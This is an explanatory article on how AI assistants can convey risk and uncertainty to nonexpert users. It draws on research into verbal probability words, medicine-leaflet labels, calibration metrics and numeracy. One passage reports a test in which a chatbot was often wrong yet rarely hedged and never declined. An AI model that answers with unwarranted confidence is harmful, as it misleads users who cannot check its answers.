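# How AI Systems Should Express Risk and Uncertainty to Nonexpert Users

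## What has to be conveyed when an answer involves risk or doubt?

Risk communication means telling people about possible harms, and how sure anyone can be of them, so that they can decide what to do. Doctors, weather forecasters and food regulators all do it, and psychologists have studied how people interpret what they say since at least the 1960s. AI assistants, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, now do it too, whenever someone asks about a symptom, a pension or a wild mushroom. The people who ask are often not experts and can seldom check the answer against their own knowledge, so they rely heavily on its wording.

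Suppose a 74-year-old woman asks an assistant whether a new arthritis tablet is safe. The assistant replies that the tablet is generally safe, that serious stomach bleeding is a "rare" side effect, and that it is "fairly confident" of this. "Rare" is a probability word, a word or phrase that expresses how likely something is. "Fairly confident" is a hedge, a phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. The table compares the reply with invented facts.

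| What she needs to know | The facts in this invented case | What the reply offers |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the harm is | 5 in 10,000 people bleed in their first year on the tablet | "rare" |
| How bad the harm is | Most people who bleed spend a week in hospital, and 1 in 10 dies | "serious" |
| How good the evidence is | In the only trial, 3 of 6,000 patients bled; hardly any patients were over 70 | nothing |
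| How likely the assistant is to be right | On questions of this kind it is right 8 times in 10 | "fairly confident", perhaps |

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If the side effect were a mild rash, the chance would be the same, but few people would care. A second, larger trial with the same result would not change the figure but would make it much more certain. If the assistant has confused the tablet with another that has a similar name, its figure may be correct for the wrong medicine.

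"Fairly confident" causes the most trouble, because the woman cannot tell whether it refers to the trial, the assistant's grasp of the trial, or her own prospects. American intelligence agencies have met the same problem. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), forbids analysts to combine a degree of likelihood, which refers to an event, with a confidence level, which refers to the basis for their judgment, in the same sentence. A research note from the National Intelligence University describes senior readers whose questions showed confusion when assessments combined the two. Even under this rule, a confidence level can be ambiguous, because it may reflect both the quality of the sources and the analyst's own understanding of the topic, which are separate rows in the table above.

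### Uncertainty about a figure and doubt about the evidence

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reviewed how experts in many fields express what they do not know, and found that the main division lay between two levels. Direct uncertainty concerns the fact, number or hypothesis itself. A speaker can often put it as a probability or a range. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the knowledge underneath, and usually comes out as a list of caveats or a grade.

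In their example, someone flips a coin and covers it unseen, and the chance of heads is ½. But if the person who supplied the coin might be a trickster, the coin could have two heads. The chance of heads then depends on how seriously to take that possibility, which rests on evidence that nobody can easily reduce to a number.

For the tablet, three bleeds among 6,000 patients are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 15 in 10,000. This range is a 95% confidence interval, the usual statistical range for chance variation in a sample, and it expresses the direct uncertainty. It does not include the indirect uncertainty due to the shortage of patients over 70, so the true rate for a woman of 74 could lie outside it.

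Good evidence can still leave an answer uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues cite a review of an immunotherapy for cancer by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. The review's best estimate was a 6% lower risk of dying over a given period for patients who received the treatment, with a range from 17% lower to 6% higher. The reviewers rated this evidence "high", the top rating on the GRADE scale of evidence quality, even though it left open whether the treatment helped at all. Conversely, a large but badly designed study can produce a narrow range around a wrong figure.

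The assistant's own reliability can be treated as a form of indirect uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues put the credibility of a witness in a criminal trial in that category, and to the user an assistant is a kind of witness. It is still practical to keep the assistant's reliability separate from the quality of the research, because the woman can check the assistant against the leaflet in the box within a minute, while only a new clinical trial can supply the missing data on patients over 70.

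### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, regardless of how likely it is to do so. Risk combines the chance that a harm occurs with how bad it would be. The difference mattered in October 2015, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), placed processed meat such as bacon and ham in its Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", which also contains tobacco smoking and asbestos. The trade magazine FoodBev quoted a headline of the time that read "processed meats rank alongside smoking as cancer causes".

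Processed meat and tobacco are in the same cancer classification group, but they do not carry the same risk. According to WHO's *Carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015), the groups describe how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. The same document attributes about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat, and about 1 million to tobacco. *Bacon, sandwich ham and salami* (Patrick and Johnson, 2019), an article for the charity Cancer Research UK, uses banana skins and cars as a comparison. Both definitely cause accidents, so a system that only identifies hazards would put them in the same category.

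Their article, since updated, also gives the figures that the classification left out. In a British study of half a million adults over almost seven years, 45 of every 10,000 people who ate less than 11 grams of processed and red meat a day developed bowel cancer. Among people who ate 79 grams a day, about three slices of ham, 14 more per 10,000 did. The label "Group 1" shows neither the absolute risk, which is the chance of developing the cancer (45 or 59 in 10,000), nor the relative risk, which is the researchers' comparison of the two groups (an increase of 32%).

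IARC's label for red meat, "probably carcinogenic", is if anything more confusing, because it contains a probability word. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that IARC attaches no number to "probably", and that the term is closer to a summary of the evidence than to a statement of chance. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, attribute the 2015 alarm largely to the failure to distinguish hazard clearly from risk.

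An answer can report both the size of an effect and the strength of the evidence for it. *Health effects associated with consumption of processed meat* (Haile, Harding and McGlaughlin, 2025) conservatively estimated that eating processed meat is associated with at least a 7% increase in the risk of colorectal cancer, and gave the finding a separate rating of two stars. That rating doesn't measure only the strength of the evidence, because two stars can reflect either a weak relationship or inconsistent studies. It also seems to conflict with IARC's verdict that the evidence was convincing, so a user who sees both needs to be told that experts grade evidence by different rules.

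### From estimate to decision

van der Bles and colleagues organise the subject around an old model of communication, the political scientist Harold Lasswell's: who communicates what, in what form, to whom and to what effect. For an assistant that answers one person's question, a shorter chain will do:

estimate → wording → the reader's interpretation → the reader's decision

An estimate about a drug may be out of date, come from patients unlike the user, or belong to a different drug. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave several chatbots extracts from news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher and date. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Newer systems have long since replaced the models in that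 test, but it shows two separate faults, since many answers were wrong and the wording gave readers almost no sign of it.

An AI system can also choose the wrong words for a sound estimate. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested this step alone by giving nine language models (the systems on which assistants run) samples from known probability distributions and having them pick a phrase from a fixed list. The phrases often did not track the size of the numbers, and this happened more often for uncertainty than for likelihood. People also choose phrases that do not match their estimates, and Ulmer and colleagues list politeness, a wish to persuade, and fear of being blamed for a confident mistake as reasons.

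Readers have to turn a word like "rare" back into a probability, and laypeople often arrive at a different one from what the writer intended. Hedges can also be misread. A reader used to tactful doctors may take "fairly confident" as a gentle way of giving bad news.

A reader who understands everything in an answer can still decide badly if the answer leaves something out. The woman may understand "5 in 10,000" but not know how many people her age bleed without the tablet, or how much pain it would spare her. Reliance, which means acting on an assistant's answer, is what matters here. It differs from trust, which is an attitude, because she may take the tablet even if she distrusts the assistant.

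Errors along the chain can add up or cancel out. If she takes "rare" to mean 1 in 100, her figure is twenty times too high, and she may refuse a medicine she would otherwise have wanted. But if the true rate were 1 in 100 and the assistant's estimate were twenty times too low, the same misreading would give her the right figure by accident. An experiment that measures only people's final decisions can miss both mistakes.

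### Calibration and discrimination

A single right or wrong answer can't show much about whether a system was justified in calling itself "fairly confident", so researchers look at many answers together. They study stated confidence, which is the certainty a system's answers express in words or numbers. They also study internal confidence, which they measure from the model itself, for example from the probability it assigns to its answer or how often it repeats that answer over several tries.

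An assistant is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Suppose an assistant gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right. Its accuracy is 70%, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points on these answers. Ten answers are too few to show that it is overconfident in general, since a perfectly calibrated assistant would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance.

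Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The assistant in the example has none, because it gave the same 90% confidence to its seven good answers and its three bad ones. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a common measure of discrimination, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They report 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early model, on multiple-choice questions.

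For calibration the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *B* is the number of bins, and *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, while acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The next table compares three invented assistants that each get the same seven of ten questions right. It uses a separate bin for each level of confidence.

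| Stated confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the seven right answers, 85% on the three wrong ones | 0.29 | 1 |

The assistant that always states 70% has a perfect calibration score but doesn't help the user decide which answers to look up, while the one with the worst calibration score sorts its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. (Its score also depends on the bins: with all ten answers in one bin, its ECE falls to 0.22.) *Metacognition*, the technical name for judging one's own knowledge, therefore includes both calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads the user to misinterpret the confidence score, and a complete lack of discrimination makes it uninformative.

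A person with one question about one tablet will take the third assistant's "85%" at face value. They would have to see hundreds of its answers, and learn which were right, to work out that the figure is a warning. Calibration is therefore the more pressing of the two for occasional users. It is not enough by itself, because users' confidence in an answer may track its accuracy less well than the model's internal confidence does. Researchers call this difference the calibration gap.

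### Numeracy

These quantities are all numbers, and people differ greatly in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers in daily life. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests numeracy in its Survey of Adult Skills, which in 2023 covered people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. According to the OECD's *Adult numeracy skills*, 25% of adults on average scored at Level 1 or below, ranging from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile. Adults at Level 1 can do basic calculations with whole numbers or money and find a single figure in a table, but may struggle with tasks that take several steps. Only 14% reached Levels 4 or 5, where people can work with rates and ratios and critically evaluate statistical claims.

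Users need both literacy and numeracy to understand an assistant's typed answer about risk. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that, on average, 31% of adults have low scores in literacy, numeracy or both, with 24% in England and 37% in the United States. The survey excludes people over 65, many of whom take several medicines. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* shows that 55-to-65-year-olds already score below younger adults.

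To find her chance of dying from the tablet, the 74-year-old woman would have to start with 5 in 10,000 and then take a tenth of that to get 5 in 100,000. An assistant can do that calculation for her.

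## What do people hear when something is called "likely", "common" or "rare"?

The woman with arthritis has to turn "rare" back into a chance before she can weigh it against her pain. Researchers study how readers do this in three ways. They ask for the single number that best fits a word, ask for the range of numbers it could cover, or give a number and ask which words suit it. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, tried all three methods on 18 expressions and found that they gave very similar results. "Probable" and "likely" were interchangeable, and "likely" was closer to 50% than "unlikely" was.

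When Reagan and colleagues asked people to put numbers into words, they used only multiples of 5% from 5% to 95%, but the chances that patients read about are often far below 1%. Answers also depend on the exact question. Someone who thinks "rare" means 1 in 1,000 may expect to be unlucky, and so give a higher number when asked about their own risk than when asked what the word means. Studies of side effects have asked both questions.

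### Averages that describe almost nobody

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average percentages that people gave to 52 expressions in 20 studies of students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the questions and instructions differed. "Certain" averaged 95%, and "never" 1%. They also found a rough rule that adding "very" halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%. They thought the averages were stable enough to make it worth giving each expression an agreed number.

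"Possible" was an exception, because it meant distinctly different things to different people. Strictly, the word rules out only a chance of zero, but many people use it to mean roughly an even chance. Spedden and Ryan (1992), in *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications*, report that the study averages Mosteller and Youtz collected ranged from 27% to 55% for "possible" and from 62% to 80% for "probable".

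Spedden and Ryan then asked 76 graduate students of health management to rate a chemical that scientists had classified as a "possible human carcinogen". The scale ran from 0% (definitely does not cause cancer in humans) to 100% (definitely does). Half the students rated "possible" first and half rated "probable" first, and the average for "possible" was 43% in both groups. But that average described almost none of the students. Only three answered between 31% and 49%, about a third said 50%, and the rest were scattered widely.

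### The European side-effect labels

In 1998 the European Commission recommended five labels for the frequency of side effects in medicine leaflets, each tied to a numerical range. It did not base these ranges on what readers took the words to mean. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses the same ranges in its templates for product information.

The table compares those ranges with how laypeople interpret the same words. The lay interpretations come from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies published between 1967 and 2020. The last column uses data from the four studies that reported individual answers.

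| Label | Official range | Average lay reading | Lowest and highest individual readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 5% and 100% |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 59% | 10% and 100% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 18% | 0% and 90% |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10% | 0% and 80% |
| Very rare | under 0.01% | too few studies to pool | too few studies to pool |

Readers' estimates are off by the most percentage points for "common", but by the largest ratio for "rare", where the average estimate is at least 100 times the official chance. For a dangerous side effect, the ratio better shows how badly the word misleads. In the invented case of the arthritis tablet, 5 in 10,000 patients bleed, so the assistant was correct under the European rule to call bleeding "rare". If the woman reads that word as the average layperson does, she will overestimate her chance of bleeding,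 and therefore of dying from the tablet, by a factor of 200.

Readers also see fewer steps in the scale than its designers intended. "Very common" and "common" have almost the same average in the table, whereas the rule for "very" would put "very common" near 80%. That average comes from only three studies and has a wide margin of error, but a survey of 1,003 adults in England found the same thing. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84.4% of the respondents took "very common" to mean more than 1 in 10 when the side effect was mild, and 81.2% took "common" to mean that too.

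Averages like these show how people interpret the words, but not how much better they would have done with a number. To measure that, researchers have to give similar people two versions of the same leaflet. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials that did this. Everyone read a short leaflet about a drug, and the versions differed only in whether they gave the frequency of side effects in words or in numbers. The trials produced 2,145 observations from a smaller number of people, because many participants judged more than one side effect.

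People who read "common" gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher than people who saw the number. The difference was about 32 points for "very common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". The last two differences are smaller partly because those words describe much lower chances, but ten points is still a huge error when the true chance is below 0.1%.

In nearly all these trials, participants imagined an illness and a prescription. The exception was a study of heart patients in Leeds. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry recruited 120 people who had recently had a heart attack or bypass surgery and were taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Some read that the statin can cause constipation, and others read that it can cause pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas that is much more serious. Half of each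 group saw the European label and half saw the rate. Everyone then estimated their own chance of having the side effect.

| Side effect | True rate | Average estimate after reading the label | Average estimate after reading the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | 2.5% | 34.2% ("common") | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | 18.0% ("rare") | 2.1% |

Most of these patients had no formal educational qualifications, so they resemble the users of a public assistant more than the students in many earlier studies do. They could look back at the sheet while they answered, so forgetting does not explain their errors. But they were estimating their own risk, and they had been on the drug for a median of six months. That experience gave them good reason to answer below the official rate if they had had no trouble, or above it if they had constipation. The researchers assigned patients to the word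 or the number in a random order, so such experience is unlikely to explain the gap between the two versions.

People match the European scale better when they turn numbers into words than when they turn words into numbers. Cheung, Wee and colleagues (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, gave 240 cancer and arthritis patients in Singapore five frequencies and asked them to choose one of the scale's five labels for each. About half chose the official label for 1 in 5 ("very common") and for 1 in 40 ("common"), and 42% did so for 1 in 20,000 ("very rare"). Fewer chose the official label for the other two frequencies. Only 29% called 1 in 200 "uncommon", while 45% called it "common". For 1 in 4,000, 24% chose "rare", and the most popular choice was "uncommon".

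About half the patients in Singapore thought "common" was the best label for a chance of 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Constipation had the same rate in the Leeds study, but patients there who read "common" put the chance at 34%. The two groups differed in many ways, but the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. The Singapore patients saw five labels and frequencies as low as 1 in 20,000, so they could spread the labels over the whole range. A patient reading a leaflet, or a user reading an assistant's answer, may see one word and no range. A writer can therefore check that a label suits the number and still mislead readers who see only the label.

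### Why the spread between readers matters

Regulators could redefine "common" to match the higher frequencies people take it to mean, but there may be no word that people read as low enough for very rare side effects. Knapp and colleagues suggested that "very common" might suit side effects that affect more than half of patients, and "common" those that affect 10% to 50%, though they wanted much more research first. In a general practice study cited by Büchter and colleagues, the terms with the lowest readings were "rarely", at 7.5%, and "almost never", at 9.9%, both far above a risk of 1 in 5,000 (0.02%).

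Moving the labels would also leave the disagreement between readers untouched. Suppose that a side effect has a true chance *p*, and that each of *n* readers takes the word for it to mean some chance *r_i*, with an average of *r̄*. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-p)^2=(\bar r-p)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The first part is the error of the average reader, and a regulator can bring it to zero by reserving the word for chances that match what readers, on average, take it to mean. This doesn't reduce the second part, the spread between readers. In Spedden and Ryan's survey, the standard deviation of the answers for "possible" was 22 percentage points in one group and 27 in the other. Even if scientists had used "possible" only for chances of exactly 43%, the typical reader would have been off by more than 20 points.

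Changing the word can't correct two readers who err in opposite directions, although a different word might produce a smaller spread of estimates. Suppose a side effect has a 10% chance of occurring, and one reader takes "occasional" to mean 2% while another takes it to mean 40%. A weaker word would bring the second reader's estimate closer to 10% but push the first reader's further below it. A writer who knows only the average estimate can't see either error or correct both.

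The size of the spread depends on how it is measured. The range for "rare", 0% to 80%, reflects only the two most extreme answers in the sample, so one careless answer can stretch it. Standard deviations are better evidence, and Büchter and colleagues found large ones throughout the trials they pooled. Averages also vary between studies. In the review by Andreadis and colleagues, they ran from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common", but only from 66% to 74% for "probable", which fits the stability Mosteller and Youtz reported. The labels Europe chose for its leaflets seem to be among the less stable ones, at least in health.

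Andreadis and colleagues go further and conclude that there is no assurance that patients will see a "common" outcome as more likely than a "rare" one. But the overlap between the two ranges shows only that one person's "rare" can be higher than another person's "common", not that a single person would put them in the wrong order. Most people seem to keep the order even of words that are much closer in meaning. Of the 76 students in Spedden and Ryan's survey, 65 gave "probable" a higher number than "possible", and those who gave a high number to one word tended to give a high number to the other. Each reader seems to order the words fairly consistently, but the writer can't see what numbers that reader attaches to them. An answer that ranks three side effects in words may therefore convey their order and still leave the reader with the wrong idea of how likely each one is.

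### From the reading to the decision

A misreading does harm only if it changes what people do or how they feel. Büchter and colleagues found five comparisons, with 780 observations, in which people rated how likely they would be to take or keep taking the medicine. On a six-point scale, those who saw numbers rated themselves more likely to do so than those who saw words, by 1.45 points when the side effect was "very common", 0.90 points when it was "common" and 0.39 points when it was "rare". More willingness is not always better, since some medicines are not worth their side effects. But people who were put off because they overestimated the risk many times over were basing their decision on a mistake.

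The patients in Leeds were already taking the statin they were asked about. Those who read that constipation was "common" were more likely than those who read "2.5%" to say the information would influence their decision to keep taking it. There was no clear difference for pancreatitis, although patients misread its risk by a much larger factor and it is more dangerous than constipation. With 30 patients in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

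Cheung and colleagues found no effect when they described a trial of a new painkiller to their patients in Singapore. The proportion willing to take part was 35.4% when the risks were given as frequencies, 32.5% when they were given as percentages and 35.9% when they were given in the European words. This doesn't cancel the other results, because a yes-or-no question is less sensitive than a six-point scale and joining a trial is a different decision from taking a prescription. But it does show that a large error in reading a risk doesn't always change the choice.

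The survey of 1,003 English adults helps to explain why. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets*, asked participants to imagine a new drug and say how likely they were to get one of its side effects, either dizziness or kidney failure. Here each label came with its number, as current European guidance recommends.

| Description in the survey | Thought the side effect "likely" or "very likely" to happen to them |
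|---|---|
| Very common (more than 1 in 10) | 51.9% |
| Common (up to 1 in 10) | 45.0% |
| Uncommon (up to 1 in 100) | 8.1% |
| Rare (up to 1 in 1,000) | 5.8% |
| Very rare (up to 1 in 10,000) | 4.1% |

The second row is clear evidence of a mistake, because almost half the participants expected the side effect even though they had read that it would affect at most 1 person in 10. The first row is more ambiguous, since "more than 1 in 10" has no upper limit and could mean 6 in 10. Expectations dropped sharply between "common" and "uncommon" but changed little after that, although the chance kept falling by a factor of ten at each step.

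Elsewhere in the survey, the same people had estimated how many patients in 10,000 each label stood for. For most labels, Webster and colleagues found no link between misreading the label and how strongly people expected the side effect, though people who overestimated "very rare" were less inclined to expect a very rare side effect themselves. The estimates concerned other symptoms, such as nausea and seizures, so the survey may have missed some of the connection. Still, the result suggests that readers do not judge their own risk from the number they attach to a word. Their expectations were more closely related to their attitudes to medicines. Participants who thought they were sensitive to medicines, or that medicines were harmful in general, expected side effects more strongly. So did people without academic qualifications when the side effect was "uncommon" or rarer, perhaps because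 "1 in 10,000" meant little to them.

Expecting side effects can itself make people feel unwell, which is called the nocebo effect. Yang and colleagues describe a double-blind trial in which every participant took a placebo tablet. Among those who had read the standard negative wording about side effects, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who had read a positive version. The trial compared two ways of framing a risk, not words with numbers, so it is plausible but not demonstrated that an alarming label causes harm.

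### Numbers help, but do not cure the problem

Readers who are given a number often overestimate the risk too. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled, average estimates ranged from 3% to 54% when the risk was described in words and from 2% to 20% when it was given as a number. In the trials that reported how many people stated the number correctly, only 9% to 50% of those who saw it did so. Patients in Leeds who could see "0.04% (that is, 4 out of 10 000)" on the page estimated their own chance at 2.1% on average, about 50 times too high.

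Büchter and colleagues suggest that some readers overestimate risk because they have trouble with numbers, and others because they think they are more at risk than the average patient. Also, when the true chance is close to zero, there is little room to guess too low, so nearly all mistakes are overestimates, and a few very high guesses can raise the average of a small group. These errors inflate the estimates for both versions of a leaflet, so the difference between the versions is better evidence of how people interpret the words than the raw estimates are.

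Printing both the word and the number, as the European guidance now advises, can make a risk seem larger than printing the number alone. In a trial with 339 people reported by Yang and colleagues, adding the label to a numerical range raised the estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug that the researchers asked about, and four of the increases were statistically significant.

The standard leaflet conveys even basic facts poorly. In a randomised comparison, *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects* (2018), between 0% and 11.3% of people who read the standard leaflet could say how many patients get each of four side effects. Among people who read a "drug facts box", a short table of figures, the range was 68.1% to 75.8%. It was lower, at 52.6% to 55.8%, when the box came with reading instructions.

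Knapp and colleagues wanted the European labels withdrawn, but they grant that labels divide a long list of side effects into manageable parts (one of the two statins had 26 listed) and suit rates that nobody knows precisely. Andreadis and colleagues found that the majority preferred numbers, alone or together with words, in 10 of 12 groups of patients and other laypeople, although many doctors believe that patients prefer words. The preference for numbers is weaker among people with little schooling. In Singapore, patients who had at most finished primary school liked frequencies, percentages and words about equally.

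The reviews agree, but they are less independent than they look. Two British research groups ran all ten trials in the 2014 meta-analysis, and several of those trials appear again in the 2021 review and in the review by Yang and colleagues, which covers the literature up to July 2026. Yang and colleagues included 28 reports and rated the certainty of the evidence for each kind of outcome. They have moderate certainty that verbal labels make side effects seem more likely than numbers do. The effect is large and many experiments have reproduced it, but what people think about a risk is only an indirect measure of what happens to them, and many of the experiments used fictional products. The certainty is low for effects on behaviour. It is very low for safety because no study had directly compared medication errors or adverse drug events under different wordings.

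## Why does the same word change meaning, and can a fixed scale prevent it?

The same person can read "likely" as a higher chance in one answer than in the next, depending on what event it describes, how bad that event would be and why the speaker seems to have chosen the word. Mosteller and Youtz wanted to give each probability word an agreed number, but that would work only if readers took a word the same way in every sentence. Two phrases can also suggest the same number but lead a reader to opposite decisions.

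### How common the event is

The base rate of an event is how often it happens in general. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) tested whether it changes how people interpret such expressions. In their first experiment, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical situations. In the second, students interpreted matched forecasts on similar subjects, but about events that a separate group had rated as more or less probable. People took "possible" and stronger words such as "usually" to mean a higher chance when the event was more common. Their interpretations of words such as "rarely" shifted much less.

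The students' answers looked like some kind of average of the word's own meaning and the base rate. A simple version of that idea is

$$r = w\,m + (1-w)\,b$$

where *m* is the chance the word suggests by itself, *b* is the base rate the reader has in mind, *w* is the weight she gives the word, and *r* is the chance she ends up with. Suppose "likely" means 70% to her and she weighs the two equally. She will then take "likely" to mean 80% for an event that she thinks happens 90% of the time, and 40% for one that she thinks happens 10% of the time.

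This averaging would make sense if the speaker knew nothing about base rates. But an assistant that calls a side effect "likely" should already have accounted for how common it is. If a reader then mixes in her own impression, which may come from one neighbour's bad experience, she makes an adjustment the estimate didn't need.

### How bad the event is

People also tend to read a probability word as a higher chance when the event is worse. Weber and Hilton (1990) suggested a "worry effect", in which severe events draw attention to higher probabilities. The effect is hard to isolate because the worst events are usually uncommon. Fischer and Jungermann (1996), in *Rarely occurring headaches and rarely occurring blindness*, asked whether "rarely" means the same for both. Blindness is much worse than a headache but much less common, so severity could raise the reader's estimate while the base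 rate lowers it.

In a survey of 1,003 English adults, the base rate of a side effect seems to have influenced how people interpreted risk words more than its severity did. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets*, asked some participants about headaches or nausea and others about seizures or difficulty breathing. For all 19 expressions tested, participants gave lower estimates of likelihood for the severe side effects. Webster and colleagues suggest that people have more experience of headaches than of seizures, so examples come to mind more easily and make a headache seem more likely.

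Researchers can test severity alone only by holding the base rate steady, as Harris and Corner (2011) did for environmental risks. Ulmer and colleagues list that study among several in which people took the same expression to mean a higher chance when the consequences were worse, even with base rates controlled. Severity therefore has its own effect, but the base rate may have a stronger one. When the woman with arthritis reads that stomach bleeding is "rare", the seriousness of bleeding may raise her estimate and her never having met anyone who had it may lower it, and nobody can predict which will matter more to her.

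### Whether the speaker is being tactful

Politeness, as well as worry, could explain the severity effect. People often use probability words to soften what they say. Someone who says "you might be misinformed" usually has little doubt. A patient who hears a doctor say "possibly" may suspect the same softening, especially if the news is bad.

*Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) tested this explanation with 810 people in France. Participants imagined that their family doctor had told them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and "possibly" from deafness. Around 4% of French people developed each condition in a year. Participants rated how well each multiple of 10%, up to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact. The table gives the average of the percentages they rated as the best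 match.

| Condition | Thought the doctor was being tactful | Best match, if they heard uncertainty | Best match, if they heard tact | Best match, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 17% | 57% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness | 60% | 55% | 74% | 67% |

The averages in the uncertainty and tact columns barely change between the two conditions, but the number of people in each column does. The share of people who thought the doctor was being tactful was 43 percentage points higher for deafness than for insomnia, and those people gave answers about 17 points higher than the others did. Multiplying the two gives a difference of about 7 points, which accounts for nearly all of the severity effect in this experiment. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was uncertain about both conditions, the effect disappeared, with averages of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

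This evidence is limited because participants sorted themselves into the two groups after giving their ratings. Some may have settled on a high chance of deafness for another reason and then explained it by the doctor's tact. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also left out 131 people who thought insomnia was the worse news. This made the pattern clearer, but the result applies only to people who judged the severity of the two conditions as expected.

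Listeners have some reason to suspect that a speaker's choice of phrase reflects more than the probability. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) asked 132 Americans how they would warn a friend of a 50% chance that a second-hand car would break down and a 50% chance that some shares would lose value. Participants chose from seven phrases, ranging from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and then gave their reason for the choice. About 42% of the reasons were tact or caution in case they were wrong.

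Speakers who wanted only to convey the probability chose a phrase that was too weak in about 10% of cases, compared with about 39% for speakers who were trying to be tactful. But in both groups, a third of the choices were too strong. A listener who assumes that every tactful speaker plays down bad news, and raises the estimate to compensate, will therefore often overestimate the risk. A doctor who says "possibly" may well just be uncertain, in which case raising the estimate introduces an error.

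Using numbers does not fully prevent this. The four experiments in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception* used statements such as "there is a 50% probability that your stocks will lose their value", and some of the experiments varied whether the speaker was blunt or tactful. Summarising this line of research, Sirota and Juanchich report that listeners who thought speakers were being polite or cautious adjusted both numerical and verbal probabilities upwards.

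### Which outcome the phrase draws attention to

Probability words also have a direction. "A small chance" draws attention to the possibility that something will happen, and "doubtful" to the possibility that it won't, even if both mean 20%. In a retrospective on this research, Teigen (2025) describes an early experiment about two forecasters. Forecaster A thought it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and forecaster B thought it "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group judged that B had the higher probability in mind. Another group imagined that the price did reach $20 and chose which forecaster had been more right. Two-thirds chose A, whose wording drew attention to the price reaching $20, although it suggested a lower probability.

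In the 1990s Teigen and a colleague, Wibecke Brun, devised a way to test a phrase's direction by having people complete a sentence containing it. People tend to complete "it is possible that she will win because" with reasons why she would win, and "it is not certain that she will win because" with reasons why she would lose.

Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, also studied how a phrase's direction affects decisions. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) recount in *Verbal probabilities* that, in that study, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" it would be effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

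An assistant could tell the woman with arthritis that there is "a small chance" the tablet will cause bleeding, or that it is "doubtful" it will. The first reads as a warning and the second as reassurance. For this reason, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, object that probability words carry implicit recommendations. They write about intelligence analysts, who are supposed to inform policy without steering it, but the same objection applies when a user asks only for the facts about a drug.

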